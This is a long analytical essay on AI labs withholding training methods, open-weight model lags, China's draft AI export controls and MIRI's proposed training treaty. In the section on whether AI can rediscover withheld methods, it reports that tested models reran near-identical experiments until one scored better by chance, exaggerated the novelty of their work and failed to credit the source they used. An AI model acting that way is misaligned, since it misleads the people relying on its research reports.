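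TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* attributes just over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, about 1% of the total. These focused on reasoning and on having Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which would be useful for reinforcement learning. Anthropic said that data attached to the requests led it to specific DeepSeek researchers. If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek was willing to take a rival's outputs even though the rival had forbidden it. But the published accusation does not place these exchanges before R1's release, so they are weak evidence about how DeepSeek trained R1.

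Two outside researchers quoted by Scientific American found DeepSeek's denial credible. Huan Sun of Ohio State University said it was as convincing as one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face refereed the paper and helped lead one of the projects to reproduce R1. He could not be completely sure the denial was true, but he thought other laboratories' results showed that the recipe worked without OpenAI's examples.

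It is still unclear whether DeepSeek deliberately used outputs from OpenAI's models, because it has not published its training data. But a developer clearly does not need o1's reasoning to build a similar model. Moonshot's Kimi k1.5, announced in the same week as R1, scored 77.5% on the 2024 AIME. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot had found that reinforcement learning worked without tree search or a model to score each step. The strongest evidence comes from developers who tried the published recipe on other base models.

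### Reproductions, and the base models they needed

DeepSeek published R1's weights under a permissive licence, along with code for running the model, but not the full training data or the training code. Other groups had to create their own versions of both.

The cheapest reproduction was TinyZero, which Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley released within days. They trained small Qwen models on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For less than $30, a model with 3 billion weights learned to try combinations, check them and start again, but a model with half a billion weights didn't. TinyZero showed that the mechanism was real and easy to reproduce, but playing a number game is a much narrower skill than o1's general ability in mathematics.

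Larger attempts used the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model. DeepSeek had reported 47% on the 2024 AIME after applying reinforcement learning to this model. In March 2025 a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, a method that reached 50% with the same model. Open-Reasoner-Zero reached about 48% using the older PPO algorithm.

The ByteDance team's first attempt, using ordinary GRPO, scored only 30%. To close the gap, the researchers had to loosen the limit on updates and discard questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, among other changes. DeepSeek's January paper had given the formula but not its settings, and a skilled team needed about two months and further experiments to make it work.

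Hugging Face's Open-R1 project started by using R1 itself to generate hundreds of thousands of worked solutions, then trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on them. The trained model performed about as well as the one of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The project recreated a missing dataset but did not rediscover the method, since it relied on R1 as a teacher.

R1 was unusually useful for training other models because it showed its reasoning. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this with o1 and notes how well R1 could train smaller models. In DeepSeek's own tests, the 32-billion-weight Qwen model scored 47% after reinforcement learning and 72.6% after training on R1's solutions. For anyone with a modest budget, copying R1 worked much better than repeating its training. OpenAI had withheld o1's reasoning from rivals for four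 months when R1 provided a public substitute.

Each of these reproductions began with a base model that somebody else had released, and the choice of model mattered a lot. DeepSeek's early attempts with 7-billion and 16-billion-weight models had failed, but the method later worked on the 7-billion-weight Qwen2-Math, which Alibaba had trained heavily on mathematics. Gandhi and colleagues at Stanford compared two models of equal size on the game used for TinyZero. After the same training, the Qwen model solved about 60% of the problems and the Llama model about 30%. The Qwen model already tended to check its work and backtrack. The Llama model caught up when the researchers trained it on examples of this behaviour before that training.

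Qwen's strength also makes some of the reproductions look better than they are. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards, and its score on a standard test rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Llama models and Ai2's Olmo gained little or nothing from random rewards. Much of Qwen's improvement may therefore come from bringing out habits it learned in pre-training, and a small experiment on Qwen alone is weak evidence of how well a method would work on other models.

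The French company Mistral AI, which had a strong base model of its own, provided a better test. In June 2025 it described Magistral, which it had trained with a modified form of GRPO and without solutions from any other reasoning model. Training raised Magistral's score on the 2024 AIME by nearly 50 points, to about 74%, close to R1's. Mistral could do this five months after DeepSeek's paper because it already had the engineers, the chips and the base model. A group without those could do similar work only by starting from weights that Alibaba, Meta or DeepSeek had chosen to release.

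## How fast public knowledge falls behind when leading laboratories stop publishing

DeepSeek needed 130 days to match one method OpenAI had withheld. The leading American laboratories now withhold most of what they know about training, so outsiders have to keep rediscovering the laboratories' new methods. How far outsiders fall behind depends on how useful those methods are and how much research others still publish.

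### From the GPT-4 report to 2026

In March 2023, OpenAI published a report of about 100 pages on GPT-4 that omitted the model's size, the network's layers, the training settings and the mixture of training text, all of which its GPT-3 paper had described. The report cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Sutskever told *The Verge* that week that competition was the more pressing reason, and that safety would matter more later. The report did disclose one result useful to rivals, which was that OpenAI had used training runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict accurately how well GPT-4 would predict text. This made a very large run look like a much safer investment.

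Google restricted publication more gradually. Its researchers had published the transformer in 2017, and its laboratory DeepMind had published the Chinchilla rule in 2022. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, after speaking to seven current and former DeepMind researchers, that the laboratory was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now. DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year, and an embargo sets outsiders back less than permanent secrecy because they eventually learn the method.

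By 2026 laboratories routinely launched models without technical details. OpenAI described the safeguards on GPT-5.6 but not its size, architecture, training data or methods, according to the DeepLearning.AI newsletter *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*. Anthropic let the independent evaluator METR study its internal research that autumn, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

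The laboratories have become more open about how well their models predict text. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for its models after pre-training, going back to GPT-3.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki conceding that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Kaplan responded in December with Anthropic's curve. Both wanted laboratories to have a common measure for pacing development. Rivals can learn from the figures how fast the leaders are improving, but very little about how they do it.

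### Who still publishes

The most detailed public accounts of training near the frontier now come from China. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model described the network design, the low-precision arithmetic that made training cheaper, and how the company divided the work among its chips. DeepSeek later released much of the supporting code, and with V3.2 a year later it described a way to process long texts with less computation. Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu have published similar reports. The reports usually include little about the training data, so readers can learn most of the method but have to find their own text to train on.

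Universities and individuals also add to public knowledge, although they can rarely test an idea on a large model. One example is Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's weights during training. The researcher Keller Jordan developed it in 2024 for a public contest to train a model as good as the smallest GPT-2 in the least time. The contest started from Karpathy's reproduction, which took 45 minutes on eight H100 chips, and by January 2025 contestants had cut this to three minutes. Some of that gain came from software that used the chips better, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. But Moonshot then tested Muon at a larger scale and published a report that it needed about half the compute of the usual procedure. Moonshot also adapted Muon for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, and published that work too.

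Jordan has since joined OpenAI, so the next such idea may stay private. The public also depends on a few companies to test ideas on large models, which is the expensive part. If the Chinese developers stopped publishing, as new export rules might require, academics would still produce ideas, but outsiders would find it much harder to learn which ones work at that scale.

### How far behind open-weight models are

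Nobody can measure public knowledge directly, so researchers measure the lag between closed and open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, did this for hacking skills in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Its American counterpart, CAISI, assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in several fields. Epoch AI used its index of many benchmarks, and lists newer results for particular skills in *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compared benchmarks whose questions are public with those whose questions are secret.

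| Source | Test | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Epoch AI | Hacking index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
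| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

AISI gave each model five attempts at each short task, found the closed model with about the same success rate, and counted the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On the longer tests, GLM-5.2 did only as well as Opus 4.5, from the previous November. One longer test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI trusts the longer tests less because it has fewer of them.

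The gap in hacking had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI's internal tests had found for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. But AISI warned that this does not show whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overstated their lag.

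For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April with a score of 151.6, higher than any closed model had scored before Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025 with 153.5. By score alone, Kimi K2.6 was therefore about five months behind on the day of its release. The lag then grew by a day every day until a better open model appeared.

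The scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI also recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. This generous test produces the four-month average. The average rises to six months if the open model's best estimate must be higher than the closed model's, which is closer to what most people would mean by catching up.

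All the estimates in the table are consistent with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which puts the lag at less than a year, but they show no clear trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the general average lag rose slightly from its figure of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, while the lag AISI measured in hacking fell. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of R1. Epoch AI measured a longer lag in hacking in October 2026 than AISI had for the short tasks in July, but they used different tests, so the difference may mean nothing.

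### What a benchmark lag misses

These lags are all measured from a closed model's release, but laboratories have their models for some time before that. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before it announced the model. Someone who matched GPT-4 four months after its release would have been 11 months behind OpenAI. Epoch AI notes that its estimate probably understates the gap, because closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models, for safety or commercial reasons.

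The measured lag also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Open-weight models do relatively worse on private benchmarks, and Epoch AI thinks their developers may tune them more aggressively to the public ones. If so, the lag of eight to ten months better reflects the gap in general ability, though it comes from only eight benchmarks.

Even an honest score is weak evidence of how reliable a model is at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. The two best models score about the same on the general index, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on these tasks. An open model that matches last winter's closed model on the index may therefore still be noticeably worse at office work.

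A lag of only a few months can also accompany a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) finds that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60. CAISI's full assessment found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

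For some purposes, though, an open model doesn't have to be at the frontier. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Open models are also often cheaper. One of AISI's long hacking tests cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.5. A defender preparing for a particular kind of attack needs to know when an open model will first be able to carry it out, and an average lag is a poor guide to that date.

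### What withheld methods are worth in compute

Another way to value secret methods is to estimate the extra compute an outsider would need without them. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks from different years on a common scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on its ability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimated both from the results. Comparing ability with training compute, they found that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year.

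Suppose a developer can use only today's methods, while everyone else keeps improving at this rate. After *t* years, the developer needs 6ᵗ times as much compute as the others to train an equally good model, which is 6 times as much after one year and 36 times after two. The Allen Institute trained its Olmo 3 reasoning model on 1,024 chips. If the institute kept using today's methods, it would need about 6,100 of those chips after one year, and about 37,000 after two, to match what others could do by then with 1,024.

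| Improvement in efficiency | 4 months | 7 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 1.4× | 1.9× | 3× | 9× |
| 6-fold a year | 1.8× | 2.8× | 6× | 36× |
| 6-fold every six months | 3.3× | 8.1× | 36× | 1,296× |

AISI's lag of four to seven months thus corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 to 2.8. DeepMind's six-month embargo would correspond to a factor of about 2.4 if it covered every improvement. A large company can make up this difference by buying or renting more chips, but a university often can't. The top row uses an older estimate, from 2024, and shows how much the result depends on the assumed rate. The bottom row shows the effect of progress becoming twice as fast.

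The calculation's main assumption is that public research stands still, which is false. If public methods improved half as fast as private ones on a logarithmic scale, the penalty would be only about 2.4-fold after one year and sixfold after two. Some evidence suggests that open-weight developers keep improving their methods. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Their scores on Epoch AI's index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. About half of the improvement therefore came from sources other than better base models, mainly later training and longer reasoning, though not necessarily from published methods.

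The figure of 36 also rests on the assumption that the average rate of improvement is steady and the same for everyone, but Gundlach and colleagues found that large developers gained much more from the transformer than small ones did. Ho and colleagues' estimate includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms. An old method may never reach the same ability, because useful training text is limited, and the calculation would then understate the disadvantage of relying on frozen knowledge.

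The calculation also leaves out other ways outsiders can obtain secrets. Besides independent development, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* lists theft, distillation, access bought through intermediaries and releases by competitors. An outsider who can use several of these routes gets a substitute as soon as the fastest one succeeds.

Methods don't account for the whole measured lag either. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* attributes an American lead of about seven months to a tenfold advantage in compute. If better methods cut the compute needed sixfold a year, however, they would take about 15 months to make up for a tenfold shortage. If the shortage is that large for individual models, Chinese developers are catching up faster than this average rate of progress would allow.

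One comparison in Epoch AI's data offers similar evidence. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much compute as OpenAI, while average progress over that time would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 2.3. Moonshot may have used better methods, benefited from distillation or prepared its model more closely for the benchmarks. The comparison may also be wrong, since Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models have typically been too high, and the same could be true of estimates for OpenAI's models.

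### Whether AI can rediscover withheld methods

Withholding a method would achieve little if anyone could ask an AI system to reinvent it. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested this with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Researchers published SDPO in January 2026, too late for two strong models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to have seen it. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access, and asked for a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one.

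GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at best 35% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by combining older methods it already had. Its technique also slowed training, and after adjusting for this, Owen and Bye put the gain at only 15% of SDPO's. Fable 5 reached 2%, effectively no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and both exaggerated the novelty of their work. A developer relying on them would have needed skilled people to check the results.

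Epoch AI then tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra did best of all with a partial version of SDPO, though it didn't acknowledge the source. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 didn't match the original result even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Publication clearly helped, but readers still had to get the method working.

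Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, reached a similar conclusion about invention after asking AI agents without internet access to improve a training procedure. Some agents succeeded, but none found a fundamentally new method, and the best results used techniques similar to those already in the literature.

These tests suggest that keeping a method secret still has some value in late 2026, because outsiders can't yet get it from a hosted model on demand. They don't show that rediscovery is hard for people. When DeepSeek developed R1, it had far more compute, a skilled team and o1's published scores to aim for, whereas the agents had no sign that a much better technique existed. SDPO is also only one method, and others may be easier or harder to find. Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better on such work than those of a year earlier. If this improvement continues,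 a developer may soon be able to rediscover an unpublished technique by paying for enough experiments. Withholding the technique would then protect the leader mainly against people who can't afford those experiments.

### Whether the lag will widen

The leading laboratories appear to be speeding up. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other laboratories' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI and saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

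OpenAI's figures show a sharper change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the prediction error of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The error had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the preceding years. OpenAI published figures for only 13 models, and better prediction of code need not make a model seven times more useful. On Epoch AI's general index, the record rose from 155 in December 2025 to 162 in June 2026. In its November newsletter, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, a gain of almost 12 points in five months. That is about twice the earlier rate of 14 points a year and close to METR's central estimate.

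Kaplan's account suggests that unpublished methods explain much of this. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 in 2024, so in two years Anthropic got well past that model with less than three times its training compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because a laboratory needs it to find out which methods work. An outsider with few chips therefore lacks both the secret methods and the compute to search for its own.

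Suppose open-weight models start five months behind, and the leaders then double their pace while everyone else carries on as before. For the first five months the measured lag stays at five months, because the open developers are still catching up with models from before the acceleration. After that it grows by half a month every month, reaching 8.5 months after a year and 14.5 after two. The difference in ability grows from the first day, and after a year it equals 17 months of progress at the old pace, up from five.

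If the open developers also doubled their pace and stayed equally far behind in ability, the lag would shrink to two and a half months, because the leaders would cover that distance in half the time. Open-weight developers can already use much of the same help, since AI accounts for most of METR's estimated speed-up and they can rent the leading hosted models or run open ones. But the leaders can use new models before anyone else, and they have more chips to run the experiments those models generate.

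The gap therefore seems more likely than not to widen, mainly because the leaders have both of these advantages and publish so little of what they learn. The evidence is still thin. Epoch AI's last general comparison ended in May 2026, before much of the acceleration. At that time, the best closed models led by an average of 8 points. Another comparison of scores would show the gap widening sooner than the lag in months would.

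## China's draft export controls and a proposed treaty on AI training

Chinese companies release most of the strongest open-weight models, and on 16 October 2026 China's government proposed controls on exports of AI technology. When Meta closed its best models, developers could turn to other suppliers. But a state can restrict many suppliers at once, and several states acting together could restrict nearly all of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that opposes building superhuman AI for now, drafted such an agreement between states in November 2025. Neither proposal could undo the years of open publication that came before it.

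### From the July consultations to the October draft

Chinese officials had been talking with AI companies since June about limiting foreign access, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Reuters reported on the talks on 7 July and named Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) as participants. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) describes a two-tier plan in which weaker models would need a simple licence and stronger ones would face closer control and monitoring. The plan covered both open-weight and closed models.

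Officials also considered making it an offence under the 2015 National Security Law to steal or leak a company's model technology, according to RANE's *China: Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). Later that month, Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that the Commerce Ministry was consulting chip companies too.

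The talks became public less than a month after the American order that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5. RANE also notes that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which anyone could download, was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws. Beijing therefore had a recent example of a rival restricting its models and a Chinese model that raised similar concerns about hacking.

The October draft was much less restrictive of open models than some of the options discussed in July. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) told reporters that it had listened to the main companies beforehand and taken the industry's needs into account. Those companies win foreign users by releasing weights, so they had a reason to argue for an exemption. It is hard to know how much they influenced the draft.

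### What the draft would restrict

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export at all, or may export only with a licence. In Announcement No. 48, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Rong (2026), in *No Getting Away: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, sets out the thresholds. The core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model meets any one of these conditions:

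- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The compute condition probably matters least. By a common approximation, training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has 32 billion active weights and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A successor would need more than 30 times as much compute to reach the threshold. Even Anthropic stayed below the threshold for most of the models it released in 2026, according to Kaplan, its chief science officer.

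The number of weights is easy to check, but a developer can stay just below the threshold. Rong gives the example of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has only 1.6 trillion weights but still ranks in the world's top ten. The ranking condition would cover it, and would keep up with the frontier without anyone revising a threshold. But the result depends on whose ranking the ministry uses, and a model can drop out of the top ten just because others overtake it.

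Some models would face controls regardless of size. The draft would restrict the export of models trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" and prohibit the export of those trained on "core data", the category most closely tied to national security. It would also restrict systems of AI agents that pass certain tests, such as choosing correctly among at least 200 outside tools 90% of the time. According to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), the proposals also cover chip design and large computing clusters. Companies could still sell finished chips abroad.

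How much a company would have to do depends on the way its technology leaves China:

| Route abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use a hosted model through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| A company puts a lightweight version on customers' devices | Outside the controls |
| The model or method is already public | Outside the controls |
| A company releases the weights of a restricted model | Licence, granted almost automatically |
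| A company installs a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| A company installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
| A company sells or licenses restricted technology to a foreign buyer | Licence |

The ministry promises that companies will generally be able to release models openly as soon as they file. Caixin's *China restricts or bans exports of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power* (2026) also reports that future open releases would qualify for automatic licences. A company would therefore need a proper licence to install a model for one foreign bank, but could release the same model to the whole world after a formality, which is odd if the controls are meant to contain dangerous models.

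Moonshot could publish Kimi K3 without asking, but under the draft it would have to file before publishing a restricted successor, even if the licence were automatic. The ministry could then tighten the licence's terms without creating a new system of control. Catherine Thorbecke argues similarly in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of models but is making clear that it could.

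### The registration rule already in force

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the ministry before exporting any listed technology. They must name the recipient and destination, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the price. The rule covers sales of ownership, licences for use abroad and foreign takeovers, including deals already under way on that date. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

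Registration lets the ministry see what is leaving the country, but doesn't by itself stop a deal. It also isn't obvious that a company has to register before releasing new weights. An open licence allows people abroad to use Chinese technology, but the ministry doesn't mention open releases among the transactions that require registration.

The ministry accepted comments until 15 November. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the registration rule would stay in force until the final rules replaced it. The ministry had apparently not published a final catalogue by early December, in which case the registration rule still applies and the licensing rules do not.

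Because the ministry exempts anything already public, a company that fears stricter rules can avoid them by publishing before the draft becomes final. Civitai users responded similarly when the site warned that it would delete certain models. There is no good evidence yet that Chinese developers have rushed to publish, but they are still releasing models. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported a week after the draft that Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, was available to download.

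### What the rule could do about Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TMTPost's *Ten-trillion-parameter models are bound to be locked in a cage* (2026), so its size alone would put it well inside the restricted category. But Moonshot published the weights on 27 July 2026, 81 days before the draft. Rong concludes that the open versions of K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which is also over the limit, face no real restriction. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is over the limit too, but Baidu kept it closed, so the exemption doesn't apply.

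Copying K3 is slow but practical. At four bits per weight, its files would take up about 1.4 terabytes, which a 100-megabit connection could download in about 31 hours. Running the model is harder because Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. These would cost about $3,100 a day at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for R1. Few individuals would pay this, but a hosting company can share the cost among thousands of customers. The Chinese ministry has no authority over such a company if it is in Texas or Frankfurt.

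Beijing could still refuse to license an open release of K3's successor. Foreigners would then keep K3 but could use the new model only as a hosted service, if at all.

The effect abroad would depend largely on how many companies the ministry refused. If only Moonshot had to stop, its users could turn to Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba. If the ministry refused Chinese companies generally, users would still have suppliers such as Meta, Reflection and Mistral. In October 2026, Meta's best open-weight model was still behind K3, so foreign users would have noticed the loss of Chinese releases fairly soon.

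Other controls would cover what Moonshot never published. If a company in the Gulf wanted Moonshot to install an unreleased successor in its data centre, hand over the training code and help its staff adapt the model, Moonshot would need a licence for the restricted technology. Chinese law defines technology exports broadly enough to include technical services. If the licence were refused, the customer would not get the weights or help from people who know which parts of the training are difficult.

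Employees are harder to control than contracts. An engineer who leaves Moonshot for a foreign laboratory isn't selling the company or licensing a patent, and the registration rule has no provision on job changes. The government and employers have other ways to discourage people from leaving. In March 2025 *The Information* reported that DeepSeek's owner was holding some employees' passports. Such measures can slow the spread of know-how, but they may also make talented people less willing to work there.

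A foreign buyer can also acquire a whole team. Manus, a company that built a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that December Meta agreed to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the deal in April 2026. In August Manus announced that it was independent again. Rong thinks the case gave an important push to the new controls. It also shows that when technology lies in a company's staff and private code, a government can still block the company's sale, even after they have moved abroad.

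### Why Beijing might want these controls

Officials describe the revision as routine. The ministry says it has updated the catalogue several times since 2001 and isn't targeting any country. It gives safety as one reason for the AI entries, and its main example is software that writes and alters malicious code. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, says in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that regular updates help prevent others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technology.

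Rong sees a larger change, in which China puts ownership of its technology first and gains leverage in talks on AI. China has used the catalogue this way before. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the ministry added recommendation algorithms like TikTok's to the catalogue. ByteDance then needed the Chinese government's permission to include its algorithm in a sale. This gave the government leverage because ByteDance had never published the algorithm.

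The draft's light treatment of open releases is the best evidence of Beijing's aims, and it suggests that hacking is not the main concern. A government mainly worried about hacking would have reason to restrict open releases most tightly, since attackers can remove their safeguards. The draft prohibits exporting technology made specifically for generating malicious code, but it exempts GLM-5.3, a general model that can produce working attacks, because its weights are already public.

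Protecting Chinese companies explains the draft better. Open releases spread Chinese models and encourage foreign developers to build on them, while selling a company or its unpublished code gives a rival something that others don't have. Still, some officials may also have wanted the stricter controls on open models that companies heard about in July. Gradient Flow sensibly concluded from those talks that Chinese open models would not disappear, but that users should stop assuming every future Chinese model would be open.

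### Where export controls still work after publication

China exempts what is public, and so does the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate their export controls. An American rule issued in January 2025 extended this kind of exemption to some closed models. It would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. If a Chinese company had released a stronger open-weight model, some American closed models could have become exportable without a licence. The US government dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

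The exemption is sensible, since an exporter gains little by withholding a closed model from a buyer who can download a better one. But it ties each country's controls to what developers elsewhere publish, so the controls can cover less every year even if the government tightens its own rules.

Several points of control remain, with different weaknesses:

| Point of control | What a government can do | How others may get around it |
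|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Refuse a licence to publish or sell them | Use a foreign developer's substitute |
| Private code, data and know-how | Restrict sales and technical help | Hire the staff or rediscover the method |
| Companies | Block foreign takeovers | Found a new company elsewhere |
| Hosted models | Order the provider to cut off users | Run an open-weight model |
| Chips | Restrict sales and monitor large clusters | Smuggle chips, use old ones or make their own |

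Chips are the only one of these that people still need after downloading a model. Somebody with K3's weights can ignore Moonshot and the Chinese ministry, but still needs enough memory and computing power to run the model, and far more to train a successor. This gives chip-exporting countries some influence over models they never owned, although at present they use it mainly against China. The need for chips is also why MIRI's plan concentrates on hardware.

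### What MIRI's draft agreement would limit

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. They define superintelligence as AI that is much better than people at nearly all mental work. They think it could cause human extinction if developers build it before learning how to control it, and they want to stop its development until that danger has passed.

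Under the proposed treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits using more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model. Developers would have to report planned training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and accept monitoring. The cap on further training of an existing model would be lower, at 10²³ operations, which matters because anyone can start from released weights. The coalition would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

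The proposed treaty's main limit on training compute is a hundred times lower than the threshold in China's draft. Training the base model behind DeepSeek-R1 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the approximation used above, so it would have been illegal under the treaty. Training a model with about 3 × 10²³ operations, as GPT-3 was, would be legal under supervision. Scher and colleagues want people to keep the benefits of existing AI, and their agreement would not try to collect every copy of a model like K3.

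To enforce the limits, governments would locate the world's AI chips, move them into declared facilities and monitor their use. These rules would apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory.

These rules would affect how people use K3 without banning it. A recommended 64-accelerator installation would normally be well above the cluster limit, so its operator would have to run K3 in a monitored facility. But three desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each could just about hold a four-bit copy. They would run it slowly, and nobody would have to report them. Chip controls can therefore limit how many people a public model serves at once without preventing individuals from using it at home.

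### Why public methods lead to controls on chips

A laboratory can keep its own discoveries secret, but MIRI's coalition would have to deal with methods that are already public. The transformer, the Chinchilla rule and DeepSeek's recipe for reasoning models are in thousands of archives. A ban on possessing them would be almost impossible to enforce and would also affect harmless uses, such as translation software and weather forecasting.

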